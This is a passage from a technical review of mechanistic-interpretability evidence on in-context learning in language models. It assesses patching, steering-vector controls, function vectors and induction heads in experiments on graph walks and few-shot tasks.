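If late states transfer the prediction on either account, patching earlier layers can test whether anything transfers before copying has taken place. This requires knowing which layers contain the induction heads. Arditi doesn't report the layers of his top-ranked heads, but results from related models suggest that many of them act before layer 16. Olsson and colleagues found most induction heads in the first half of models with 24 and 40 layers, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) places them in early-middle layers, although *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* finds them spread over various layers in Llama-3-8B. The patches at layers 14 to 30 therefore probably begin after much of the copying is done.

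A better test would patch the final position just before the first strong induction head. If the model is only copying, it has not yet looked up any successors of "bird" at that point, so the patch should transfer almost nothing. If the patch made all three grid neighbours more likely, something other than an induction head would have brought that information to the final position.

The score should leave out the word just before "bird", say "apple". A walk can always turn back, so "apple" is a valid next word, and a previous-token head may already have left a trace of it. Any later head that promotes the preceding word would then raise the contrast without copying or a map. Little transfer at this stage would not count against the structure account, because the model might keep its map at other positions and use it later.

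### Other positions, single heads and paths

Kowalyshyn and colleagues patched only the final position. Patching earlier positions would show where the information is before it gets there. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information flows between positions in Google's Gemma-2 2B on five few-shot tasks. They found that the model's lower layers build a representation of each example, influenced by the examples before it. The model then aggregates these representations, and a patch at the end of the prompt would have shown only the result.

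The pair that swaps "bird" and "rock" makes such patches possible on the graph, because each position holds the same kind of information in both prompts. A grid walk and a ring walk have to match only at the last word, so patching other positions between them would mostly replace one word with another.

On the copying account, the clean neighbours of "bird" should first be recoverable from the roughly 88 positions immediately after an earlier "bird". The words there, "apple", "car" and "milk", are the same in both prompts, but their activations carry a trace of "bird" in the clean prompt and of "rock" in the corrupt one. Restoring the clean activations at these positions should transfer most of the contrast after the previous-token heads have acted and before the induction heads do, but should have much less effect once the induction heads have acted. A model that used an undirected map could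 also learn from steps *into* "bird", whose traces lie at the "bird" positions. If restoring those positions had a large effect of its own, literal copying would not be enough to explain the result.

As a control, one could patch a nearby position where neither account predicts an effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a control in a study of how models state their confidence in an answer. Interventions at one key position and at the position right after it changed the activations by comparable amounts but had markedly different effects on the stated confidence, which general disruption could not explain.

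Patching the output of one head at a time narrows the search further. If the copying account is right, the heads with the largest effects should be the ones that score highest on repeated random tokens, and they should attend to the 88 positions. As with ablation, this result wouldn't rule out a map that the induction heads read.

Path patching separates these possibilities better. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, but a path patch lets the change reach only one chosen component. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to tell whether a component affects the output through a second component, or affects it directly while the second only strengthens or weakens that effect. On the graph, one could give the induction heads the clean output of the previous-token heads at the 88 positions, but only to compute where they attend. The final "bird" would then attend to "apple", "car" and "milk",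 as in the clean run. If this path restored nearly all of the contrast, the induction circuit would explain the prediction without a map. If much of the contrast was still missing, the next step would be to find which other path restores it.

### Compensation and the direction of the patch

Disrupting a head can also lead researchers to underestimate its importance, because other heads that are normally inactive sometimes make up for part of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which this replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so a head that normally adds 1 to the right logit appears to add only 0.3. Llama-3.1-8B probably has dozens of induction heads, and disrupting any single one may make copying look less important than it is.

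Kowalyshyn and colleagues patch from clean to corrupt, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Patching from corrupt to clean tests whether the activation is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that these tests can give different results. If the output needs both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting only one leaves it intact.

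The first pattern describes the induction circuit, which needs both previous-token heads and induction heads. The second would describe copying and structure inference if either alone were enough to predict the grid neighbours. Testing the dual-mechanism view would therefore require patching the two suspected routes separately and together, in both directions. If the routes are separate, corrupting both should do much more damage than corrupting either one.

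### Partial patches and unnatural states

Whole-state patches avoid one known illusion that can affect edits like Park and colleagues'. A patch along a single direction *v*, a vector of length one, changes an activation *h* to

$$h' = h + (p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupt}})\,v$$

where *p* is how far each run's activation extends along *v*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how *v* can mislead if it combines two unrelated directions in equal parts. One differs between the prompts but has no influence on the output. The other could influence the output but has the same value in both prompts, so it plays no part in the difference between the normal runs. The patch measures the difference along the first direction and moves half of it into the second. The output changes as intended, although the model normally uses neither direction to make this distinction.

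Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who wrote that paper, argue that patches to subspaces of the residual stream are less prone to this illusion than patches inside an MLP. This makes the illusion somewhat less of a concern for edits to the plane of the map. The final-position patches of Kowalyshyn and colleagues avoid the problem entirely because they replace every direction at once.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often interventions succeed through the wrong pathway. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and kept these pathways inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which successes depended on them. They then used a trained search to find a direction whose replacement would change the model's answer. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways for three of the four kinds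 of pathway. Standard distance measures of whether the patched activation looked natural did worse than chance at identifying the false successes on this task.

The results for unmodified models are less alarming. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did, but only when Liu and Chen searched at the final token and excluded the directions that normally carry the information. They treat these as possible cases of success through the wrong mechanism, and their test can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range.

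A whole-state patch can still create an unnatural situation, because the final state comes from a real grid walk but no real prompt puts that state at the end of a ring walk. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* argues that whether such a mismatch is a problem depends on the claim. This mismatch barely weakens the claim that late states determine the next word. It matters more for a claim about the layers after the patch, because they have to combine evidence from two graphs in a way that neither normal run requires.

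### An edge that neither prompt shows

Patching bears on inference about the graph only if the edge being tested is missing from both prompts. The pair with "bird" and "rock" swapped can be adapted to meet this condition. The original prompt would be a short walk that covers most of the grid and ends on "bird", but never crosses between "bird" and "milk". In the swapped version, "bird" takes the place of "rock", which isn't next to "milk", so neither prompt shows the edge.

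The first step is to check whether the unpatched clean run favours "milk" over "box", "opera" and "sun", the equally distant words from the earlier example. If it doesn't, there is no inferred edge for a patch to transfer. If it does, patching the final position layer by layer can show whether this preference appears before the induction heads act or only afterwards.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* offers another task that simple copying can't solve. It gives the model walks of 48 to 80 words and asks for a word two steps away from a given one, excluding any pair that appeared exactly two positions apart in the walk. Patching on these questions would at least start from answers the model could not have copied as a pair.

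The withheld-edge test would not rule out fuzzy copying, because "milk" has followed "house" and "sand", which each share a neighbour with "bird". To test for it, one could replace the traces of "house" and "sand" at the "milk" positions with traces of unrelated words, but only on the path that determines where the induction heads attend. If the support for "milk" disappeared, fuzzy copying would be the likelier explanation. If it survived, the model would have to be getting the missing edge from somewhere else.

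## What steering vectors and their controls show

Activation patching moves a state between two particular prompts, whereas steering computes one vector from many prompts and adds it to new ones. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used steering to test whether Llama-3.1-8B has a general signal for "grid" rather than "ring". A model that only recalled which word had followed which would not seem to need such a signal. If one vector shifted hundreds of new prompts towards the grid, that would look like evidence for the structure account.

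### Building and testing the vector

Kowalyshyn and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 walks on each graph, all 1,400 tokens long, and recorded the residual stream *h* at the final position. The steering vector for a layer is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{grid}} - \bar h_{\text{ring}}, \qquad h' = h + m\,v$$

The second formula describes the steering, where *m* is the strength (Kowalyshyn and colleagues call it α). A strength of 1 moves the average ring state exactly onto the average grid state. A strength of 5 moves it five times as far, and negative strengths move it in the opposite direction.

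They tested the vector on 500 new pairs of prompts at layers 20 to 28. They scored the effect as they did for patching, where 1 means the graph-family contrast reaches the level of the other prompt in the pair. The table gives averages over all pairs and layers for what appears to be the push from ring prompts towards the grid. The last two columns show controls, in which they replaced the vector with a random vector of the same length or with one computed after shuffling the labels "grid" and "ring" among the training walks.

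| Strength | Real vector | Random vector | Shuffled-label vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

For positive strengths, the effect is nearly proportional to the strength, at 0.08 to 0.09 per unit. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also report that steering is weaker in the reverse direction and that a single vector has limited effect on the logits of held-out neighbours.

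Patching after layer 26 had an effect of 0.860, about ten times the average effect of steering at strength 1. Kowalyshyn and colleagues consider these results compatible because a patch replaces the whole state with one from a matching prompt, while steering adds the same vector to every prompt. They infer that the residual stream holds both a broad graph-family direction and finer information about particular edges and contexts, which one vector can't capture.

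That reading is reasonable, but it leaves most of the transferred preference in the finer part, which would also contain copied successors of the final word. The case for the structure account therefore depends on what the broad direction represents.

### What one vector can add to a ring prompt

Suppose the experimenter places the words afresh on both graphs for every pair. A ring prompt that ends in "bird" then contains no information about where "bird" would be on the grid. Even a model with a perfect concept of grids couldn't work out from the signal "this is a grid" that "apple", "car" and "milk" are the right answers. The vector can't supply them either, because it is the same for every final word. (This argument and the calculations up to the discussion of Bigelow and colleagues are our own analysis, not published results.)

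Steering could still raise the contrast by lowering the logits of the ring neighbours. This might happen because the model represents the graph family and the added vector conflicts with the ring it has inferred. But it would also happen if the vector made any prediction less certain.

A fixed vector can also favour the right words without a map if the words keep their places across all the prompts. About a third of grid steps lead to one of the four middle words, compared with a quarter of ring steps. The average grid state should therefore support the middle words slightly more, and adding the vector would raise their logits in every prompt. The middle words have the most neighbours on the grid, so they are grid neighbours of the final word more often than they are ring neighbours. The contrast would therefore rise because grid steps lead to these words more often.

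A better test would use prompts that alternate between grid and ring walks over the same words, so that each prompt contains both sets of neighbours. A vector could then shift the prediction from one set to the other without supplying either. If it did so even when words occupied positions they never had in the training walks, the result would be hard to explain by literal copying, because the copying predictor counts all earlier visits to "bird" equally.

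### What the two controls exclude

The random vector is a control for whether any push of that length would have the same effect. At strength 5 it scores 0.019, against 0.449 for the real vector, so the direction of the push matters. The random vector also scores 0.016 at strength −5. We would expect a small positive score in both directions if a large push slightly disrupts the model and weakens whatever preference it had.

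But a random direction is as weak a control here as it was for ablation, because it may have little effect on later layers. The steering vector is a difference between averages of real states, so it is more likely to lie along directions that later layers use.

The shuffled-label vector addresses part of this problem because it also comes from real activations. Each of its two groups randomly mixes grid and ring walks, so anything unrelated to the labels should average out. Its low score shows that the real vector's effect depends on separating grid walks from ring walks.

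However, shuffling removes every difference between the two groups at once. Grid and ring walks differ in how many neighbours each word has, how often each word occurs, how soon the walk returns to a word and how predictable the next step is. Any of these differences could produce the real vector's effect, and the comparison with the shuffled vector doesn't separate them.

### A vector that only flattens predictions

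Predictability is a particular concern. On the ring, each step is a choice between two equally likely words, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. On the grid, the choice is among two, three or four words, and the average over a long walk is

$$\frac{8}{48}\log_2 2 + \frac{24}{48}\log_2 3 + \frac{16}{48}\log_2 4 \approx 1.63 \text{ bits}$$

The weights are the shares of the walk spent at corner, rim and middle words. The average grid state therefore corresponds to a flatter prediction than the average ring state, so the difference between the two states may include a direction that flattens predictions in general.

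Such a vector can score well without favouring any grid neighbour, as can a patch that erases all information about both graphs. If the contrast is −*c* on the ring prompt and +*c* on the grid prompt, making all the logits equal brings it to 0, which is a normalised effect of 0.5. The measured effect at strength 5 is 0.449, just under this limit.

The effect at strength 1 is also about the size that flattening would produce. For example, a ring prediction that gives the two neighbours 0.45 each and divides the other 0.10 evenly among the remaining 14 words has an uncertainty of 1.75 bits. A grid prediction that gives three neighbours 0.30 each and divides the rest evenly among the remaining words has 2.27 bits. Shrinking all the ring prediction's logit differences by about 19% would make it as uncertain as the grid prediction. That would move the contrast 19% of the way from −*c* to 0, for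 an effect of about 0.095, close to the 0.087 that Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured.

The match could be a coincidence, since it depends on the invented probabilities and on the contrasts being equal and opposite. It is also poorer for negative strengths, where the vector would sharpen the ring prediction and make the contrast more negative. That gives the right sign, but sharpening in the same proportion would give a score of about −0.47 at strength −5, more than twice the measured −0.192.

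The reverse test, which subtracts the vector to push a grid prompt towards the ring, could settle whether flattening is the whole explanation. If the vector only flattens, subtracting it sharpens the grid prediction and moves the contrast away from the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe steering in reverse as weaker, but the direction of the shift matters more here than its size. A consistent shift towards the ring would mean that the vector does something other than flatten.

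### A control vector that may be too short

The shuffled-label vector has another weakness, which is its length. The averages of two random groups of walks lie close together. If *s* is the typical distance of a single state from the overall average, the typical length of a difference between two random groups of 1,000 is

$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1000} + \tfrac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.045\,s$$

If the real vector is half as long as *s*, the shuffled one is about 11 times shorter than the real one. Multiplying the shuffled vector by 5 then gives a push only as large as the real vector's at a strength of about 0.45, where even the real vector would score only about 0.04. A fair comparison would stretch the shuffled vector to the length of the real one.

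Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe only the random vector as norm-matched, meaning equal in length to the real vector, so they probably left the shuffled one at its natural length. The random vector scores about 0.02 at steering strengths of both 5 and −5. The shuffled one scores −0.006 and 0.010, so its effect changes sign with the steering strength and it causes almost none of the disruption seen with the random vector. These scores are consistent with the shuffled vector being much shorter, although the difference could also arise because the two vectors point in different kinds of direction.

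### Closer controls

A better pair of graphs for this test would be the wrapped 4×4 grid and the random network proposed earlier for the accuracy curves. Every word has four neighbours on both, so each step carries 2 bits of uncertainty, and a long walk visits every word equally often. A difference of means between them could not reflect differences in predictability or word frequency. If a vector still shifted predictions in the intended direction in prompts that mix the two graphs, the effect would have to come from some other difference between them.

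It would also help to report separate logits on a ring prompt for the ring neighbours of "bird", its grid neighbours, and words that are its neighbours on neither graph. A flattening vector would lower the first group relative to the other two and leave no gap between the other two. If the grid neighbours rose above the unrelated words, the vector would be favouring them specifically, and the next step would be to check whether they were simply more common words.

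A harder random control would use vectors drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, scaled to the real vector's length. These would mostly point in directions along which real states vary. Shuffled-label vectors stretched to the same length would serve nearly the same purpose, because the difference between two large random groups is, apart from its length, close to a draw from that distribution. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times, rather than doing it once, would show how often a vector unrelated to the labels does as well as the real one. The standard errors that Kowalyshyn and colleagues report, at most 0.004, don't measure this, because they reflect variation among the tests of a given vector.

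Finally, one could build a flattening vector without using grids, by subtracting the average state of ordinary ring walks from that of ring walks with occasional jumps to random words. If this vector raised the contrast as much as the grid-minus-ring vector did, there would be little reason to call the original a graph-family signal.

### Steering as a change in the prior

The Bayesian formulation offers an account of why steering should work at all. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow and colleagues treat the prompt and the steering vector as two ways of changing the same belief. For a model that can adopt a concept or not, they write the log-odds of the concept as

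$$\log\frac{p(\text{concept})}{p(\text{not concept})} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Kowalyshyn and colleagues borrowed the same prior *b* and evidence term for their accuracy curves. Here *N* is instead the number of examples, and α is again the rate at which evidence is discounted. The new term, *a·m*, is the steering strength multiplied by a constant.

The formula assumes that the model represents the concept linearly, so that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Adding *m* copies of a fixed vector then changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. Because this change doesn't depend on the prompt, it plays the same role in the formula as the prior, so Bigelow and colleagues say that steering changes the prior while examples add evidence.

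The concept takes over when the log-odds reach zero, which happens after

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples. With invented values of *b* = −4, *a* = 1, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples without steering, 9 at strength 1 and 25 at strength −1. A small change in strength can therefore cause a large change in behaviour if the prompt is already near the transition.

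To test this, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions about whether it would say a given statement, each answered as a particular persona would. The five personas included psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. The researchers varied the number of examples and the steering strength together, averaged the model's answers over 100 sets of examples for each combination, and fit the four constants. For strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The predicted and observed transition points correlated at 0.97.

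The results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The formula also worked (0.96) on a task with three possible answers, in which the examples gave financial news the wrong sentiment labels. It worked less well (0.87) for openness, a trait the model already favours without examples.

Unlike the graph experiment, this design rules out the explanation that the vector only raises the logit of a particular answer. Half the questions call for "Yes" and half for "No", so raising the logit of "Yes" alone would help on half of them and hurt on the other half. Literal copying of earlier answers would also do poorly, so the model has to relate its answer to the content of the statement to do well.

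As with the accuracy curves, though, a good fit isn't evidence for inference over copying, because adding *a·m* to the hesitant copier's log-odds, log *v* − log *C*, gives a copier with a movable threshold. The fit supports the claim that steering and examples add to the same quantity, and "belief" is one interpretation of that quantity.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' summary of this work connects it to induction circuits, but the paper itself doesn't discuss them. The "dual nature" in its title refers to prompting and steering as two routes to one belief, not to copying and structure inference operating side by side, so the paper doesn't separately support the dual-mechanism view.

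The formula suggests a better experiment on the graphs. Kowalyshyn and colleagues steered only after 1,400 tokens, long after the model had settled on a graph. If steering shifts a prior, adding the grid-minus-ring vector to grid prompts should make the jump in accuracy come earlier. A fit to the results at some steering strengths could then predict how much earlier the jump comes at other strengths. A vector that only flattens would lower accuracy at every context length without moving the jump.

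The additive pattern held only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 on some personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on others. Outside those ranges, the answers drifted towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", however many examples the prompt contained. Steering strengths aren't directly comparable across tasks, but the graph effect at strength 5 still calls for caution, because a drift towards even odds would raise the contrast on a ring prompt.

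Persona steering worked best at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and steering at most other layers had no clear effect, whereas the graph vector was strongest in late layers. The graph vector may therefore act on a nearly complete prediction rather than on an earlier belief about the source, but the tasks are too different to tell. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect on the personas.

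### How reliable steering vectors are

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. They computed each vector as a difference of means over 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. Steering had the intended effect on average but moved about a third of all test cases in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

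Their explanation concerns the differences that go into the average, each of which is a training example's activation for the answer with the behaviour minus its activation for the answer without it. Steering had larger effects and backfired less often when these differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the two groups of activations hardly overlapped along the steering vector. In a thesis that extends this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along one direction.

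Both checks would be easy to run on the graphs. For each pair of prompts, one could subtract the ring state from the grid state and measure the angle between this difference and the steering vector. If the states mostly contain the copied successors of the final word, the differences should point in many directions, because the successors change from pair to pair. A shared signal for the graph family would make the differences point in more similar directions.

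Few graph prompts seem to have moved in the wrong direction, judging by Kowalyshyn and colleagues' standard errors. At strength 5, an error of 0.004 implies a standard deviation of about 0.09 if they calculated it over the 500 pairs, or 0.27 if they counted each pair separately at each layer. Both are well below the average effect of 0.449. The graph vector's effects are therefore more consistent than those of most vectors for assistant behaviour, but flattening would also produce consistent effects, because it works the same way on every confident prediction.

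Braun and colleagues also found that very different vectors can steer the same behaviour about equally well. They computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples, and the cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.07, which is close to unrelated, to 0.86. A vector that changes the output is therefore not necessarily the one the model normally uses to produce that output.

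### A null result in a model for tables

Patching sometimes works where steering fails altogether. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from the other rows without updating its weights. They gave it rows that followed the rule *y* = *a*·*b* + *c*. Replacing the model's whole state with one from a clean run restored the prediction almost completely at every layer.

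They then tried to steer between multiplication and plain addition. They took the average activation with *b* unchanged and subtracted the average with *b* set to 0, which reduces the rule to *y* = *c*. On new samples, adding this vector at the first layer improved the model's error by 0.0% at the strength they had chosen beforehand, and the response stayed flat at all strengths from 0 to 10. Random and shuffled vectors had equally little effect.

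Two versions of the vector computed from separate samples had a cosine similarity of 0.71, so it wasn't merely noise. But averaging had made it about 300 times shorter than the differences for individual samples, so nearly all of the information was specific to each sample. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is because TabPFN works out the task afresh through attention to the rows, while language models also have attention heads that produce a reusable vector for a task.

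The experiment's design may partly explain the null result. The values of *b* are positive as often as negative, so any part of the activation that follows the sign of *b* cancels in the average. And once *b* has been set to 0, no fixed vector can restore the product *a*·*b*, which differs for every sample. Similarly, a grid-minus-ring vector can't supply the words that would surround "bird" on a grid the model has never seen. Gupta and colleagues call their finding preliminary because it covers one task and one way of computing the vector. Steering with a vector for a rule whose inputs all remain in the table, such as *a* + *b* against *a* − *b*, would be a fairer test of whether TabPFN has a reusable signal for the task.

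## Few-shot tasks: function vectors and prompts with shuffled labels

Gupta and colleagues did not find a reusable task signal in TabPFN, but one does seem to appear in language models when they answer few-shot prompts. Suppose a prompt pairs "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", then gives "house". The answer, "casa", is not in the prompt, just as "Polish" was not in the Marie Curie example, so the model can't produce it by literal copying.

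The model might instead form a signal for the task as a whole, or it might copy more loosely, for example by attending to "perro" and "gato" and favouring related words. Researchers have used patching and steering to look for the task signal.

### What shuffled labels keep and break

Most of these experiments use a shuffled-label prompt. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an example in which "gato" follows "dog" and "perro" follows "cat". The shuffled prompt keeps the input words, the set of output words, the format and the query. It changes only which output goes with which input, so the examples no longer show a consistent relation. (The shuffled-label vector in the steering experiments was a different control, which came from mislabelling whole walks.)

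Shuffled examples still give some information about the task, because a list of English words, each followed by some Spanish word, suggests translation. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on six tasks, using only queries that it answers correctly after ten correct examples. GPT-J answered 39.1% of these queries correctly with shuffled examples and 5.5% with no examples.

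The idea that wrong examples can help follows earlier work on label correctness. As Kim (2025) recounts in *Task Schema and Binding*, Min and colleagues showed in 2022 that correct labels matter less than expected, which suggested that models rely on what they already know. Two studies from 2023 complicated this. Wei and colleagues found that larger models are better at overriding their prior associations, and Pan and colleagues separated recognising a familiar task from learning a new one.

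The GPT-J figures fit this mixed picture. Shuffled examples raise accuracy by about 34 points over no examples, and correct pairing adds another 61. How much random labels reduce accuracy also depends on the task. When a task has two equally common labels, random ones are right half the time, but randomly reassigning ten different translations leaves only one correct pair on average.

### From attention heads to a function vector

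Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that carry the information lost in shuffling. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task, save each head's output at the final position, and average it over the prompts. The queries differ, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.
2. Run the model on a shuffled prompt for that task, but replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts.
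3. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.
4. Average this gain over prompts and tasks, and rank the heads by it.
5. Add up the average outputs of the top heads for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.

For head *h* and a shuffled prompt *x̃* with correct answer *y*, the gain in step 3 is

$$\text{recovery}(h) = p(y \mid \tilde x,\; a_h \to \bar a_h) - p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

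where *a<sub>h</sub>* is the head's output and *ā<sub>h</sub>* its average over correct prompts. The shuffled prompt already contains Spanish words, so a head that only signals "answer in Spanish" should gain little here. The ranking favours heads that add something about the relation between inputs and outputs.

Todd and colleagues built a working vector from just ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. They added it at the final position of new prompts, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on the six tasks, again counting only queries the model gets right when the examples in the prompt are correct.

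| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

A task vector is similar to a function vector but comes from the whole residual stream instead of selected heads. When Todd and colleagues added the average residual stream at one layer of GPT-J, accuracy was 79.5% with shuffled examples but only 9.5% without examples, so selecting heads made a large difference.

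Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a real word in place of "x", GPT-J gave the word's antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it. Because the same vector produces a different correct answer for each word, it can't contain the answers themselves. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the words a task tends to output, but this information alone isn't enough to reproduce the vectors' effect.

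These results are hard to explain by literal copying, but a looser kind of copying may still be involved. The top heads attend mainly to the example outputs, which is where an induction head would attend if it matched the query with the example inputs. However, not all of them behave like induction heads on repeated tokens.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt tested whether function vector heads and induction heads are the same heads. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and scored every head on its recovery on shuffled prompts and its induction on repeated random tokens. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

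The scores still correlate. In most models, function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high for recovery. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry task information. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They replaced each removed head's output with its average across tasks (mean ablation) and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks.

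In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large loss, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Without the overlap control, removing induction heads had looked more harmful than removing random ones.

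The comparison somewhat favors heads chosen by recovery score, because that score measures their effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures where heads attend on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt scored and tested heads on different tasks, which shows that the heads' importance carries over to new tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. The overlap control also leaves in place the heads that score high on both measures, which are the most likely to perform fuzzy copying. The experiment therefore shows that large models can do few-shot tasks without most of their pure induction heads, but it doesn't rule out fuzzy copying by the remaining heads.

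Yin and Steinhardt examined copies of seven Pythia models saved throughout training. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that become function-vector heads have high induction scores early on, which fall as their recovery scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt tentatively suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether some heads may perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as they take on more. This would not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores hurts few-shot performance so much. The stepping-stone idea does not explain why some function-vector heads never score high on induction. Removing induction heads during training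 would test whether function-vector heads can form without them.

If one kind of head does develop from the other, copying and task inference may differ more in what a head writes than in where it attends. For example, a head that attends to "perro" could write the word itself or information about how "perro" relates to "dog".

### Task type and particular pairs

Kim similarly divides in-context learning into "task schema", the type of task (such as matching names with sports), and "binding", a particular pair (such as Tim with basketball). Kim tested nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters, including Mamba, which has no attention heads. In these prompts the answer does appear among the examples, so binding is close to what the copying account describes.

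Kim transferred the schema by patching the output of a late MLP at the final position from a prompt that pairs names with foods into one that pairs names with sports. The total probability of 50 food words rose in every trial. Kim transferred a binding by patching the whole residual stream at the final position from a prompt that pairs Tim with basketball into one that pairs him with tennis. The model then answered "basketball" in 62% of cases.

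Kim calls this a double dissociation, meaning that each intervention affects one ability but not the other. But Kim doesn't report the crossed tests that would show this, such as whether the MLP patch also transfers Tim's particular sport. The pathways also overlap, because the residual stream includes the MLP's output. We can't compare 100% with 62% directly either, because any rise in food words counts as a success for the schema, while a binding succeeds only if one exact word ranks first.

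Copying could also produce the schema result. The food prompt contains examples such as "pizza" and "sushi", and a late MLP output may raise the logits of those words. Scoring only foods that don't occur in the source prompt would show whether anything more general transfers.

The 62% figure is low, given that Kim patched OPT-1.3B at layer 22 of 24, close to the output. Some source runs may have had the wrong answer to begin with. Kim examined 24 test cases on this model and found 11 binding failures. In eight of them the model gave another example's output, and in none did it give the answer it would have given without examples.

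Kim's results on prior knowledge are harder to use because the paper reports them inconsistently. According to its discussion, binding succeeds in 41.7% of cases when the model already favours the target answer and 83.3% when it doesn't, but its table has these figures the other way round.

### The same rule with more examples

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used a task that separates the rule from the words more cleanly. Each example has three tokens, and the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule). The query gives the first two tokens, and the model must supply the third. The tokens are arbitrary, so their meanings don't help predict the third.

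The circuit has three stages, which Yang, Campbell and colleagues had described in 2025. Heads in the first stage turn the tokens of each example into variables such as "A" and "B". Heads in the second stage, at the end of the prompt, predict the next variable, and heads in the third retrieve the token that variable stands for. In Gemma 2-2B, accuracy on ABA rises from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. Mostly the same heads have the largest effects in both cases, but on ABB prompts the effect of the strongest second-stage head grows about eightfold.

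Wessel measured these effects only on prompts the models answered correctly, so the measurements with one example come from the minority of cases in which Gemma succeeded. The circuit may be weaker in the rest. The growth of these effects with more examples fits both accounts, as do the accuracy curves.

The patching results are more informative. Wessel patched head outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with none. The table gives accuracy. "Rule heads" are those in the second stage, and in the last column their outputs come from prompts with the same rule but entirely different tokens.

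| Model and rule | No patch | Rule and retrieval heads | Rule heads only | Rule heads, different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, ABA | 1.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABB | 7.5% | 72.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ABA | 2.5% | 72.0% | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ABB | 1.0% | 84.5% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABA | 0.0% | 44.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABB | 2.5% | 85.0% | 51.5% | 26.5% |

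The largest gains come from patches that include the retrieval heads. These patches may carry the answer, because their source prompts end in the same two query tokens. Patching only the retrieval heads gives 48.0% on ABA in Llama-3.1-8B. The last column uses source prompts with different tokens, so those patches can't carry the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B they work as well as patches with matching tokens, so the heads must carry something close to the rule. In Qwen 3-4B, much of what the heads carry depends on the particular tokens.

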